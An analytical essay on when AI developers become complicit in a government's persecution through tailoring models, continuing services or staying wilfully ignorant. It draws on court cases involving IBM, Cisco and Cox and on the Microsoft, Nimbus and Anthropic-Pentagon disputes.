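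| What the plaintiffs said the company supplied | Crimes the company could have aided, in Scheindlin's view |
|---|---|
| Loans and bond purchases (Barclays, UBS) | None |
| Ordinary cars and trucks for the police and army (Ford, General Motors) | None |
| Military vehicles and parts (Daimler) | Apartheid, extrajudicial killing |
| Systems for registering people by race and enforcing the pass laws (IBM, Fujitsu) | Apartheid |
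| Software for identity documents and denationalisation (IBM) | Apartheid, arbitrary denationalisation |
| Computers for the prisons department, the army and arms makers (IBM) | None |

The ordinary trucks were not enough to support a claim because they had no military customisation or similar feature linking them to an illegal use. When a second group of plaintiffs described armoured and other specialised vehicles, Scheindlin let their claims against Ford and General Motors go ahead. But customisation is only one way to make that link, because a product designed for something else can still be the means of a crime, as the insecticide Zyklon B was.

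The claim against IBM is the closest to the ministry's case. South Africa assigned black citizens to "homelands" that no other country recognised, and then stripped them of their South African citizenship. The plaintiffs said IBM had sold computers for registering these people, and that its employees had helped develop software specifically designed to produce identity documents and carry out the denationalisation. Scheindlin thought such customised systems were indispensable for segregating a nation of millions. Software can carry out much of the process of taking away someone's citizenship because it largely involves changing records.

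She dismissed the claim that IBM had aided cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The identity documents might have helped officials target people outside the areas where they were allowed to live, but computers were not the means of mistreating them. Selling computers to the prisons department also did not substantially assist torture, even though it was common knowledge that the prisons tortured political prisoners.

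Scheindlin was less strict about managers at the car companies who, according to some plaintiffs, had given the security forces the names of anti-apartheid activists. She held that this was enough of a contribution to torture, because it let the government target its opponents. Presumably she treated the two cases differently because the managers picked out individuals whom the police then interrogated, while IBM's documents covered a whole population. A model that reads believers' letters and returns the names in them does something closer to what the managers did, so its developer might be answerable for what happened in the cells as well as for the register.

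Scheindlin also used the design of the systems as evidence of what the companies knew. She called the direct allegations about IBM's knowledge "somewhat thin", but found it plausible that IBM had understood the projects because it had provided the programming expertise as well as the machines. IBM had allegedly conceded that customers might use its equipment for repression and added, "It's not really our policy to tell our customers how to conduct themselves", which Scheindlin regarded as wilful blindness.

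The case ended for reasons that had little to do with whether the software was customised. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute does not apply to conduct that takes place entirely abroad. Lawfare's *More Kiobel Fall-out* recounts that Scheindlin then dismissed the last two foreign defendants, Daimler and the arms maker Rheinmetall, which left Ford and IBM. In *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for both companies because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged any relevant conduct by the companies themselves in the United States. Ford's South African subsidiary, for example, had assembled and sold the vehicles.

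The appeals court also required the plaintiffs to show that a company had acted with the purpose of facilitating the crimes, not just with knowledge of them. According to *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), a later judgment by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, the plaintiffs alleged that IBM had developed a machine and a program in the United States to create one of the identity documents. Designing such technology there could have brought the claim within the statute, but the New York judges found too little evidence that IBM had acted with that purpose. They also did not think a company violated international law by bidding for such a contract and losing, according to Justia's *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015).

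Scheindlin thought the custom design of IBM's systems was good evidence of both contribution and knowledge. The appeals judges would not infer a criminal purpose from similar facts. In a petition to the Supreme Court published by Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (2022), the plaintiffs objected that the intent requirement would let Americans who commit wrongs in the United States escape liability. The Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

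### The Golden Shield

In May 2011, Falun Gong practitioners sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, in a federal court in California. They said the company had helped design and maintain the Golden Shield, a Chinese surveillance system that officials used to find believers, whom they then detained and tortured. By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had tailored its technology to target Falun Gong. They said its system included a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity that the software used to recognise Falun Gong users, and that Cisco engineers regularly updated them. They also said the company had trained officers of Office 610, the Communist Party body in charge of suppressing the movement.

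Cisco denied this in a statement quoted in InternetNews' *Cisco Refutes China Allegations* (2011), saying that it did not "customize our products in any way that would facilitate censorship or repression" and that it sold the same equipment in China as in other countries. Its general counsel, Chandler (2008), had made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee, saying that people often called Cisco the "plumbers" of the internet.

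Senators had been asking about a presentation by a Cisco engineer in China. eWeek reports that Chandler was "appalled" by one line in it, but said the slides merely listed the Chinese government's goals. That might be true, since sales staff often repeat a customer's aims without sharing them. A slide cannot show how the engineers wrote the software, but it can be evidence that somebody at the company knew what the customer wanted.

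A district judge dismissed the suit in 2014, finding that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that Cisco's conduct had a substantial effect on the abuses or that Cisco knew it would contribute to them. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and revived the claims against the company. It read the complaint as alleging that Cisco had helped integrate databases of Falun Gong "profiles" into a system that national, provincial and local officers could all use. The system allegedly let them follow a believer from first detection through "forced conversion", the torture meant to make believers renounce their faith, to surveillance after release.

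The judges also relied on how much the persecution had depended on the system. Each plaintiff said that the authorities could not have detected them without it, and a former Office 610 agent called it the "essential means" of managing information about three of them. Cisco's help was all the more significant because China could not then build such a system by itself. The judges compared this help with the supplies Charles Taylor provided to the rebels in Sierra Leone during an arms embargo.

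Cisco argued that its tools had lawful uses. The judges accepted that police used the Golden Shield for some legitimate work, but held that this did not make the help with persecution less substantial. This reasoning and the point about timing would also apply to a standard product. If only a few companies had a model that could read the minority's language, an ordinary subscription could be very important to the ministry.

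The judges required Cisco to have acted with knowledge and found that the complaint adequately alleged this. An internal presentation had allegedly listed the *douzheng* (which the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle") of Falun Gong among the project's main purposes. Shareholders had raised concerns about human rights abuses in seven different years, and Cisco had hired consultants who sent it news reports about the persecution.

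In a footnote, the judges said that the same allegations would probably satisfy the purpose standard too, because Cisco had allegedly benefited from tailoring its software, training and messaging to the persecution and would not have won the contracts otherwise. That inference is fair if purpose means aiming to assist, since a company that adapts a tool to win a contract wants the tool to do what the customer asks. It is weaker if purpose means wanting the crime to happen.

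On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute. Creating them is a job for Congress, and these suits inevitably involve foreign policy. Since the victims had no right to sue over the underlying abuses, they could not sue Cisco for aiding those abuses either. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. Eight justices agreed that this act does not cover aiding and abetting.

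The Court therefore decided who may sue, not whether Cisco was complicit. It made no finding on whether Cisco had customised anything for repression or knew how the authorities would use it. Before the Supreme Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding torture and the other alleged abuses. A developer could cite the ruling to show that the ministry's victims would have no claim under this statute, but not that building a system to find them would be acceptable.

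Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joining most of her opinion. She thought the majority had overruled *Sosa*, a 2004 precedent that had left room for a small class of new claims, without admitting it. She doubted that the suit would damage relations with China, because the defendant was American and both Congress and the executive had repeatedly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong. She alone thought that the torture statute covers accomplices. One of her examples was an informant who supplies sensitive information about a victim so that someone else can tailor the torture to the victim's weaknesses.

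### Knowledge, purpose and contribution

In both lawsuits, the judges drew several conclusions from the same custom work. Tailoring can be evidence that a company knew about a wrong or that it meant to help, and it can also make the help more effective. A custom feature may establish one of these and not the others, so a critic of the developer needs to consider each separately.

How much a developer learns from tailoring depends on what the customer asks it to change. If the ministry asks for its own logo and for staff to be able to log in with their existing passwords, the developer learns almost nothing about the prisons. But if it asks for a form with fields for a person's religion, meeting house and date of renunciation, whoever builds the form has a good idea of what it is for. Even then, the engineer may have seen only a list of field names, and the sales manager who met the officials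 may never have looked at the form.

Tailoring can also be evidence of purpose, because people who test and improve a tool need some idea of what counts as success. For engineers who tune the matching software, success means finding more believers. Improving translation of the minority's language is more ambiguous evidence, since clinics and courts could use it too. A developer could also tailor its product to hinder the persecution, for example by adapting the model to refuse to sort people by religion or to keep a log that defence lawyers could inspect.

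Tailoring's effect on the contribution does not depend on what anyone knew or wanted. Suppose the ministry has letters that mention 1,000 believers and wants to link each name to an address. Suppose also that, in the time available, its clerks could link 400 names by hand, 600 with the standard model, and 900 with a version trained on the ministry's own records. The standard model then accounts for 200 more people found, and the tailoring for another 300.

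A developer that the ministry has deceived might make that larger contribution innocently. Engineers who knowingly build a matching tool for the detention unit might contribute nothing if the officers find it too slow to use.

Since *Cox v. Sony*, American copyright law has used "tailored" in a much narrower sense, which few general-purpose products would fit. For judging complicity in persecution, it makes more sense to ask what a particular change did and what the developer knew when making it.

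### How developers adapt models for governments

Adapting a general-purpose model doesn't require designing a Golden Shield from scratch. One common method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The ministry might supply 50,000 old case files, each marked with an officer's decision to detain or release. The model would learn to imitate those decisions, including the officers' judgments about what made believers suspicious.

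Some developers let customers upload example files and start the training themselves. Anyone who read the files would learn what the tailoring is for, but perhaps nobody at the developer would read them. The developer's machines would then do the tailoring without any employee knowing its purpose, which is very different from IBM's programmers working on a population register. The developer could still set up checks on the files, and it has more reason to do so for a security ministry than for a chain of garden centres.

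The company that fine-tunes a model may not be the one that made it. In November 2024 the American contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict for US national security users. Meta supplied the model and allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use it, despite its policy's general ban on military uses. A contractor that adapted a model for the detention unit in this way would have the closest link to the persecution. The developer's complicity would depend largely on what it knew when it gave permission.

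Developers also train their models to decline some requests, and may relax these refusals for a particular customer. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models in response to feedback from government customers. When it announced them in June 2025, it said that they refused less when working with classified material and were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents. Fewer refusals can be harmless. For example, Anthropic has worked to make Claude usable for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which probably needs to ask about germs in ways that would be alarming from a stranger.

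If the standard version of a model can already sort letters by the writer's religion but refuses to, relaxing the refusal removes an obstacle without adding a capability. That can still be a large contribution, especially if the officers have no other way around the refusal. It is also good evidence of the developer's knowledge, as is removing any safeguard at a customer's request.

An exception to the usage policy changes only what the customer may do, unless software enforces the policy. In 2024 Anthropic published exceptions that allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its bans on uses such as censorship and designing weapons. Such an exception does not improve the model, so it matters mainly as evidence of what the developer knew and intended, like the developer's deletion of the clause to win the ministry's contract. A narrow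 exception that names the permitted work is stronger evidence than a general licence for all lawful uses. The general licence may do more harm, though, if the ministry's own laws make it a crime to attend an unregistered service.

Engineers who work at a customer's office usually learn more than they could from any contract. OpenAI's programme for the US government, launched in June 2025, offered hands-on support and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. At the ministry, support staff might see the detention unit's files and hear officers complain about believers the software had missed. They might also be the first people able to raise the alarm. Sending engineers therefore does not by itself count against a developer, but the developer can then much less easily plead ignorance, and what the engineers do after they find out matters a great deal.

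The ministry could get the most practical help from connecting the model to its databases. A model that only reads a letter can return a name, but one that can also search residence records, travel bookings and old case files can return an address, next week's train booking and the names of relatives. Database integration was central to the case against Cisco for the same reason. An engineer who writes the connection will normally see what the databases contain, but many customers can now use standard software to connect a model to their own records without the developer's help.

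These American examples document the methods, but none shows that a developer adapted its model for persecution. Most also involve agencies that do a wide range of lawful work. The closest documented parallels to the ministry's plan, such as the proposal to track Uyghurs' travel, came from people using ordinary accounts.

### Models that need no tailoring

There is a serious objection to holding developers complicit only when they tailor a product. More capable models need less tailoring, so the companies that make the most capable ones would have the least to worry about. Cisco's engineers allegedly spent years adapting a system to recognise Falun Gong users. With a capable general-purpose model, a ministry official might write a page of instructions, paste in a few sample letters and have something useful by the afternoon. The consultant in Mali used Claude to help engineer a surveillance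 platform and didn't need a special version of the model.

The objection is right about contribution. Suppose a new standard model can link 880 of the 1,000 names, and a version trained on the ministry's records can link 900. Clerks could link 400 by hand, so the standard model now accounts for 480 of the people found, up from 200, and tailoring accounts for only 20. A developer that sells the new model off the shelf contributes almost as much to the search as a developer that supplied a custom build of the old one. It would be strange to treat the first developer as more remote because its product had improved.

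Tailoring still makes a difference in languages that existing models handle poorly. In March 2025 the Guardian, with the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. Existing models could handle formal written Arabic but were much weaker on the spoken dialects. Models might also be weak in a small minority's language today, and the minority's letters would then be valuable training material. But Unit 8200 did the training itself, so a ministry with enough data and skilled staff may not need the developer to tailor anything, even where tailoring makes a large difference.

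When the recipient adapts the model, the evidence of what the developer knows also changes. Cisco allegedly learned what officials wanted while competing for the contracts. The ministry's official can instead put the same specification in the instructions to the model. If an employee of the developer reads them, the company knows about as much as it would have learned from a tender document, and a decision to continue means the same as it would for a custom product. A developer may therefore know about the persecution even if it did no custom work.

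The official who writes a general-purpose model's instructions does the tailoring, and the developer is answerable for it only through what it knows and what it continues to supply. The developer did design the model to follow almost any instruction, but if that counted as tailoring it to every use, the developer would be a custom supplier to every hospital and every swindler with an account. A truck can also carry almost anything, and Scheindlin was right to distinguish an ordinary one from an armoured vehicle built for the security forces.

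A developer can therefore be complicit without tailoring its technology, since a company that knows how the detention unit uses its standard model can contribute just as much. Tailoring is also not enough to make a developer complicit, as the work for the disease agency illustrates. It is still valuable evidence, but the kind of tailoring that deserves most attention has changed. When the standard model can already do everything the ministry wants, its training to refuse may be the only technical obstacle left. A developer that removes this training at the ministry's request might change very little in the software, yet help the detention unit more than a team of engineers could by raising the number of names matched from 880 to 900.

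## Does the power to end a service add to the developer's responsibility?

A developer that runs a model for the ministry can close the account the same day it reads about the prisons, whereas a firm that sold the ministry filing cabinets cannot take them back. If the developer leaves the account open, it may become responsible for things that happen long after it signed the contract in good faith, even if it never tailored anything for the ministry.

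### Learning the truth halfway through

When a developer provides a continuing service rather than a finished product, it helps the ministry each time an officer submits a letter, by running the model on its own computers and returning a translation. A two-year contract therefore consists of many thousands of separate acts of help, and what the developer knows can change between them. Once it learns that the detention unit relies on the account, and it can cut the unit off, every later translation is help it chooses to give while knowing what the help is for.

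Suppose two developers' models each help the unit find 20 believers a month. Both contracts cover two years, but one developer sold the ministry a copy to run on its own computers, while the other runs the service itself. Both signed in good faith and learn the truth at the end of the ninth month, after each has unknowingly helped to find 180 people. In the remaining 15 months, the sold copy will help to find another 300, but its developer contributes to those searches only through a sale it made in ignorance. The developer that runs the service will knowingly help to find another 300 unless it stops.

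This argument does not show that anyone is complicit in the first nine months. It also allows for some delay, because a developer that hears a rumour may need a few weeks to check it, and it would be reckless to act on one anonymous email and cut off a ministry that also dispatches ambulances. But if the inquiry drags on until the contract expires, the developer has in effect decided to continue providing the service.

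In the Zyklon B case, Tesch's firm delivered the gas in repeated shipments, so he could have refused the next one once he knew what the SS was doing with it. Drosihn's guilt depended on whether he had any such power. The power to stop mattered because it made continuing a choice. Without knowledge, that power adds little to responsibility. A developer can close any of its 200 million accounts, but that does not make it complicit in whatever their owners do.

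### Is it only a failure to stop?

The developer might reply that it did nothing after the ninth month. No employee touched the account, and the computers responded to the officers automatically. Most people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, the developer may be at fault for failing to prevent some of the ministry's arrests, but that is not the same as helping to make them.

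A man sets up a standing order that pays a charity every month, then discovers that the charity is a front for a gang of kidnappers and leaves the order in place. The bank sends the money automatically, and cancelling the order would take some effort, but he is still paying the kidnappers. Suppose instead that he had sold the gang a van before he knew they were kidnappers. If he could now sneak into their garage and disable the van but didn't, he would only be failing to prevent a crime.

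A developer that runs the model for the detention unit is like the man with the standing order, because it keeps using its own resources for the unit's work. A developer that handed over a copy is more like the man who sold the van. An example of a case in between is a copy that needs a licence key the developer can revoke remotely. The developer does none of the work, but it could stop the searches with almost no effort, expense or risk to itself. Failing to revoke the key may be an omission, but it is much worse than failing to break into a garage.

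Ending a service can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as patients waiting for one of the ministry's ambulances. That could justify continuing the service for a while, but it does not mean that the developer has stopped helping the detention unit.

### 163,148 notices

American judges have described the same conduct both as supplying a service and as failing to act. Cox Communications is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to trace illegal file sharing, and over roughly two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used for infringement. Cox sent warnings, suspended some connections and could end a customer's service after 13 notices. According to Sony, Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied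 that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified in the notices.

A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for supplying a product knowing that the recipients would use it to infringe copyright. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said the lower court had held Cox liable "merely for failing to terminate" its service to certain accounts.

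Thomas left copyright owners two ways to prove that a provider intended its customers to infringe. They can show that the provider induced infringement, as some file-sharing companies did by promoting their software as a tool for it, or that it tailored its service to infringement, which for Thomas means that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seemingly rejected an older test under which knowledge and a material contribution were enough.

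A general-purpose model clearly has lawful uses. If the same rule applied to persecution, the developer could keep serving the detention unit with full knowledge of the arrests, as long as it did not encourage them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability in this way. She pointed out that a provider could now sell a connection to a customer who said another company had cut him off for piracy, without risking liability. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringement, which requires an intent to help. She thought a court could sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, could be liable for the shooting without having wanted it.

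Cox won even on Sotomayor's approach, because each notice identified a connection, not the person using it. Cox could not tell whether the music had gone to a parent, a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. It knew even less about connections that served hospitals, universities or smaller internet companies. Her reasoning would help a developer that knew only that somebody in a ministry with thousands of staff was misusing a shared account. It would help much less if the developer knew that the account belonged to the detention unit, because the unit's job is to find believers, whichever officer uses the account.

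### What the copyright rule leaves open

Thomas's reasons were mostly about copyright. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for infringement by others, and he would not go beyond the few kinds of liability the Court had already recognised. He also relied on a parallel with patent law. These reasons do not apply to unlawful imprisonment or torture, for which international tribunals have convicted people who knowingly gave substantial help. The American judges who allowed the suit over Iraq's health ministry were applying a statute that, unlike the Copyright Act, expressly covers aiding and abetting.

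A developer that runs its own model can also scan requests and have the model refuse some of them, whereas Cox could not see who was using a connection or directly control what they did with it. If Cox cuts off a household, people who never shared any music may lose a connection they need for work or school, while a developer that cuts off the detention unit takes away a tool its officers use to find people to jail.

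The ruling is more than a quirk of copyright law, because the same Court had already found in *Taamneh* that a communications service has no duty to cut off customers who use it for illicit ends. Courts have good reason to be cautious. A company that risks a billion-dollar verdict whenever it hesitates will cut people off on weak evidence, and an AI developer might close the accounts of the minority's own translators and lawyers. That is a reason to be careful about which companies to punish, but it does not make it acceptable for a company to keep helping a customer when it knows what the customer is doing. In Sotomayor's example of the pirate in the shop, copyright law now lets the company sign him up, but few people would think well of it for doing so.

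### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft ended part of a service after learning more about a customer while serving it. In early 2025, its employees and members of the public worried about media reports that the Israeli military was using its Azure cloud and AI services to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used these technologies to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

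On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this kind of use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

On 25 September, Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages, and nobody at the company had looked at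 the customer's content. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers.

The statement in May was therefore less reassuring than it may have sounded. Interviews and documents can miss a great deal if the employees involved do not know what the customer is storing or do not mention it. But a company can act without reading its customers' files. Microsoft found enough in its own records to stop, about seven weeks after a newspaper had told it where to look. A developer that runs the ministry's account has similar records, including which office pays and how much it uses.

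Microsoft shut down the service under its rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It could apply that rule without deciding whether the surveillance amounted to persecution or whether a recording had led to anyone being harmed, so the shutdown was not an admission of complicity. But if Microsoft had continued the service, the evidence that led it to stop would have made it much harder to claim ignorance.

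Covington's factual findings had not changed when Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. The summary describes five measures. Microsoft is improving its human rights checks on national security contracts before it signs them, and will periodically review how its policies apply when a project or the political situation changes. It is giving employees more guidance on acceptable use and has set up a channel for reporting concerns anonymously. It is also re-examining how it manages security clearances outside the United States. Clearances could matter a great deal in the ministry's case, because an engineer with a clearance might learn what the detention unit is doing but be forbidden to tell the developer's head office.

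The periodic reviews are the measure most relevant to a continuing service, because the company's original approval can go out of date over years of supply. A check before signing would have been enough if the company had only sold a product.

Microsoft continued most of its work for the Israeli ministry. It still provides software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, and helps protect the country's networks from attack. A partial shutdown can be sensible, since a company that ends its support for a wrongful practice need not stop all its other work for that customer. But it works only if the customer cannot continue the practice through another subscription. In the case of the religious minority, translation would be an obvious concern, because the detention unit could have its letters translated through the passport office's account.

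### Promising not to stop

According to press reports at the time, the Israeli ministry planned to move the recordings to a competing cloud. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the cloud was Amazon's. In 2021, Amazon and Google had signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government to provide cloud and AI services to its agencies, including the military. The contract runs for an initial seven years.

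In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian described the terms of Israel's contract with Google and Amazon, drawing on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents and people familiar with the negotiations. According to their account, which The Wire republished, the contract forbids the companies to restrict how Israel uses their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that imposed restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The companies also cannot suspend or withdraw Israel's access, according to The Guardian's report as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they feared that foreign courts, employees or shareholders might push the companies to cut Israel off. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted the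 terms.

Google declined to say which demands it had accepted, but said its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent and cannot see their workloads. Israel's finance ministry said both companies were under "stringent contractual obligations" and refused to disclose them.

The reported terms would matter if a company learned of a troubling use. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* cites a November 2026 Guardian report that the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians. According to BriefTea's short news summary, *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, it is unclear whether the system became operational. If the leaked documents are accurate,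 Amazon could not have stopped such a project without breaking its contract, whatever it learned about the photographs.

A developer that had signed a similar contract with the ministry would be less free to stop, but it could still break the contract and pay the penalty. Most people think one should break a promise if keeping it means helping to jail innocent people. A ruinous penalty might reduce the blame for continuing, but the developer agreed to it. Similarly, a taxi driver who promised a passenger not to brake for anybody could not use that promise as an excuse for hitting someone who stepped into the road.

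Giving up the right to leave also changes what a developer should consider before it signs. Suppose a ministry with a clean record has a 5 per cent chance each year of beginning to persecute people. If the developer can end the contract at any time, it can leave when persecution begins. If it commits itself for seven years, it has to decide whether to serve the ministry in the seventh year using only what it knows in the first. The chance that persecution will begin within those seven years is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30 per cent.

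Governments have good reason to limit a supplier's power to end a service. No country would want a foreign company to be able to cut off services its tax office or hospitals rely on because of bad press. But a contract can require long notice before such services end and still let the developer immediately stop work that helps to persecute people. The Nimbus terms, as reported, make no such distinction. They let Israel use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A limit based on the customer's own law would not protect the religious minority if its worship were illegal.

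### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US government had a similar worry about depending on a supplier. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The dispute over the company's two remaining restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, reached a crisis in February 2026.

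According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

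Anthropic doubted that AI was reliable enough for autonomous weapons and argued that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. He had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on the two designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August the federal judge in San Francisco who found unlawful retaliation struck down one of them. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

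Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Until it does, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

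The majority's concern is hard to reconcile with the San Francisco court's description of Claude Gov, in which Anthropic enforced its usage policy only through the contract. On those facts, Anthropic had little practical power to shut anything down mid-operation. But a model can also refuse a request because of its training, and a commander who cannot predict these refusals has a real problem. Clear limits in the contract reduce this problem, because the customer knows in advance which uses the developer will not support and can plan alternatives.

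The dispute also shows how expensive a refusal can be. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. If the ministry belonged to the developer's own government and threatened a similar blacklisting, the developer would deserve less blame for giving in than one that simply wanted the fee. But it would still be helping to jail believers, and losing even a very large contract is not the kind of duress that excuses a bank teller for handing over money at gunpoint.

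### Ending a service and threatening to end it

Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude to the department without supporting its use for autonomous weapons or surveillance. It was not trying to force the department to give up either one, and the government, not Anthropic, moved to end the relationship. Smith described Microsoft's decision in similarly modest terms, telling employees that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that every company decides what to offer its customers.

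Withdrawing help from a wrong differs from using the withdrawal as leverage. When the developer closes the detention unit's account, it stops contributing and leaves the ministry to decide what to do next. If it threatens to shut down the ambulance dispatch system unless the ministry frees its prisoners, it is trying to control the ministry's conduct, and patients may be harmed as a result. The argument from continuing service supports closing the detention unit's account, but it does not justify the threat to the ambulances, which are not part of the persecution.

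Threatening to end a service can sometimes achieve more than ending it. A ministry that depends heavily on the model might release some believers to keep it, whereas a developer that has already left has nothing more to offer. But a company that supplied dozens of governments and regularly threatened them over their policies would have political power that no voter had given it. This objection is weaker when the company threatens to withdraw only the service that supports the wrong, and demands only that the wrong stop.

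A developer can also use negotiation as an excuse to continue, since the officers keep submitting letters while the two sides talk. At 20 believers a month, the developer would help find another 60 people during three months of talks. It can avoid this by suspending the detention unit's access before negotiating. Along with its shutdown, Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms of service. A similar offer to the detention unit's ministry would let officials give a good explanation if they had one, and the developer would not help with any more arrests while it waited.

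A hospital or a passport office may need months of notice to move to another system, but the detention unit could use that time to finish searching its backlog of letters and save the results. The developer therefore has good reason to give the ministry's ordinary offices plenty of time and to cut off the detention unit without warning. If they all share one account and the developer cannot separate them, it will have to weigh the harm to patients from a quick shutdown against the number of believers the unit could find during a slow one.

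## How much must a developer find out about a customer?

If responsibility depends on knowledge, a developer has an incentive to stay ignorant. It could sign the ministry's contract without asking who will use the model, and tell its staff not to look. Courts had a way of dealing with this tactic long before AI. Standards for corporate conduct go further, because under them a company should investigate its customers before anything has gone wrong.

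### A deep fryer without patent markings

In the leading American case, the US firm Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with deep fryers in 1997. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The model it copied was for sale outside the United States, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention the copying, and the lawyer did not find SEB's patent.

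SEB sued, and in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) the Supreme Court held that inducing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge of the infringement, but that wilful blindness satisfies this requirement. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning it. Eight justices thought a jury could find both in Pentalpha's choice of which model to copy and its failure to tell its lawyer about the copying.

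The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. It is negligence if nobody at the developer wonders what the ministry will do with the model, although the prisons are in the news. The managers are reckless if they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the model will help to jail believers and sign without asking. They are wilfully blind if they think it almost certain and order an engineer to delete, unread, a report showing which office sends the letters.

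A lower court had ruled that "deliberate indifference" to a known risk was enough. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability and because indifference requires no effort to avoid finding out. So if a developer's staff do not normally read customers' requests, continuing not to read them is probably not deliberate avoidance, but switching off the usual monitoring for the ministry's account might be.

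Pentalpha's dealings with its lawyer also show how a check can be a sham. If a developer hires a human rights consultant to review a contract but doesn't disclose that the customer runs prisons, it learns nothing from the consultant's opinion.

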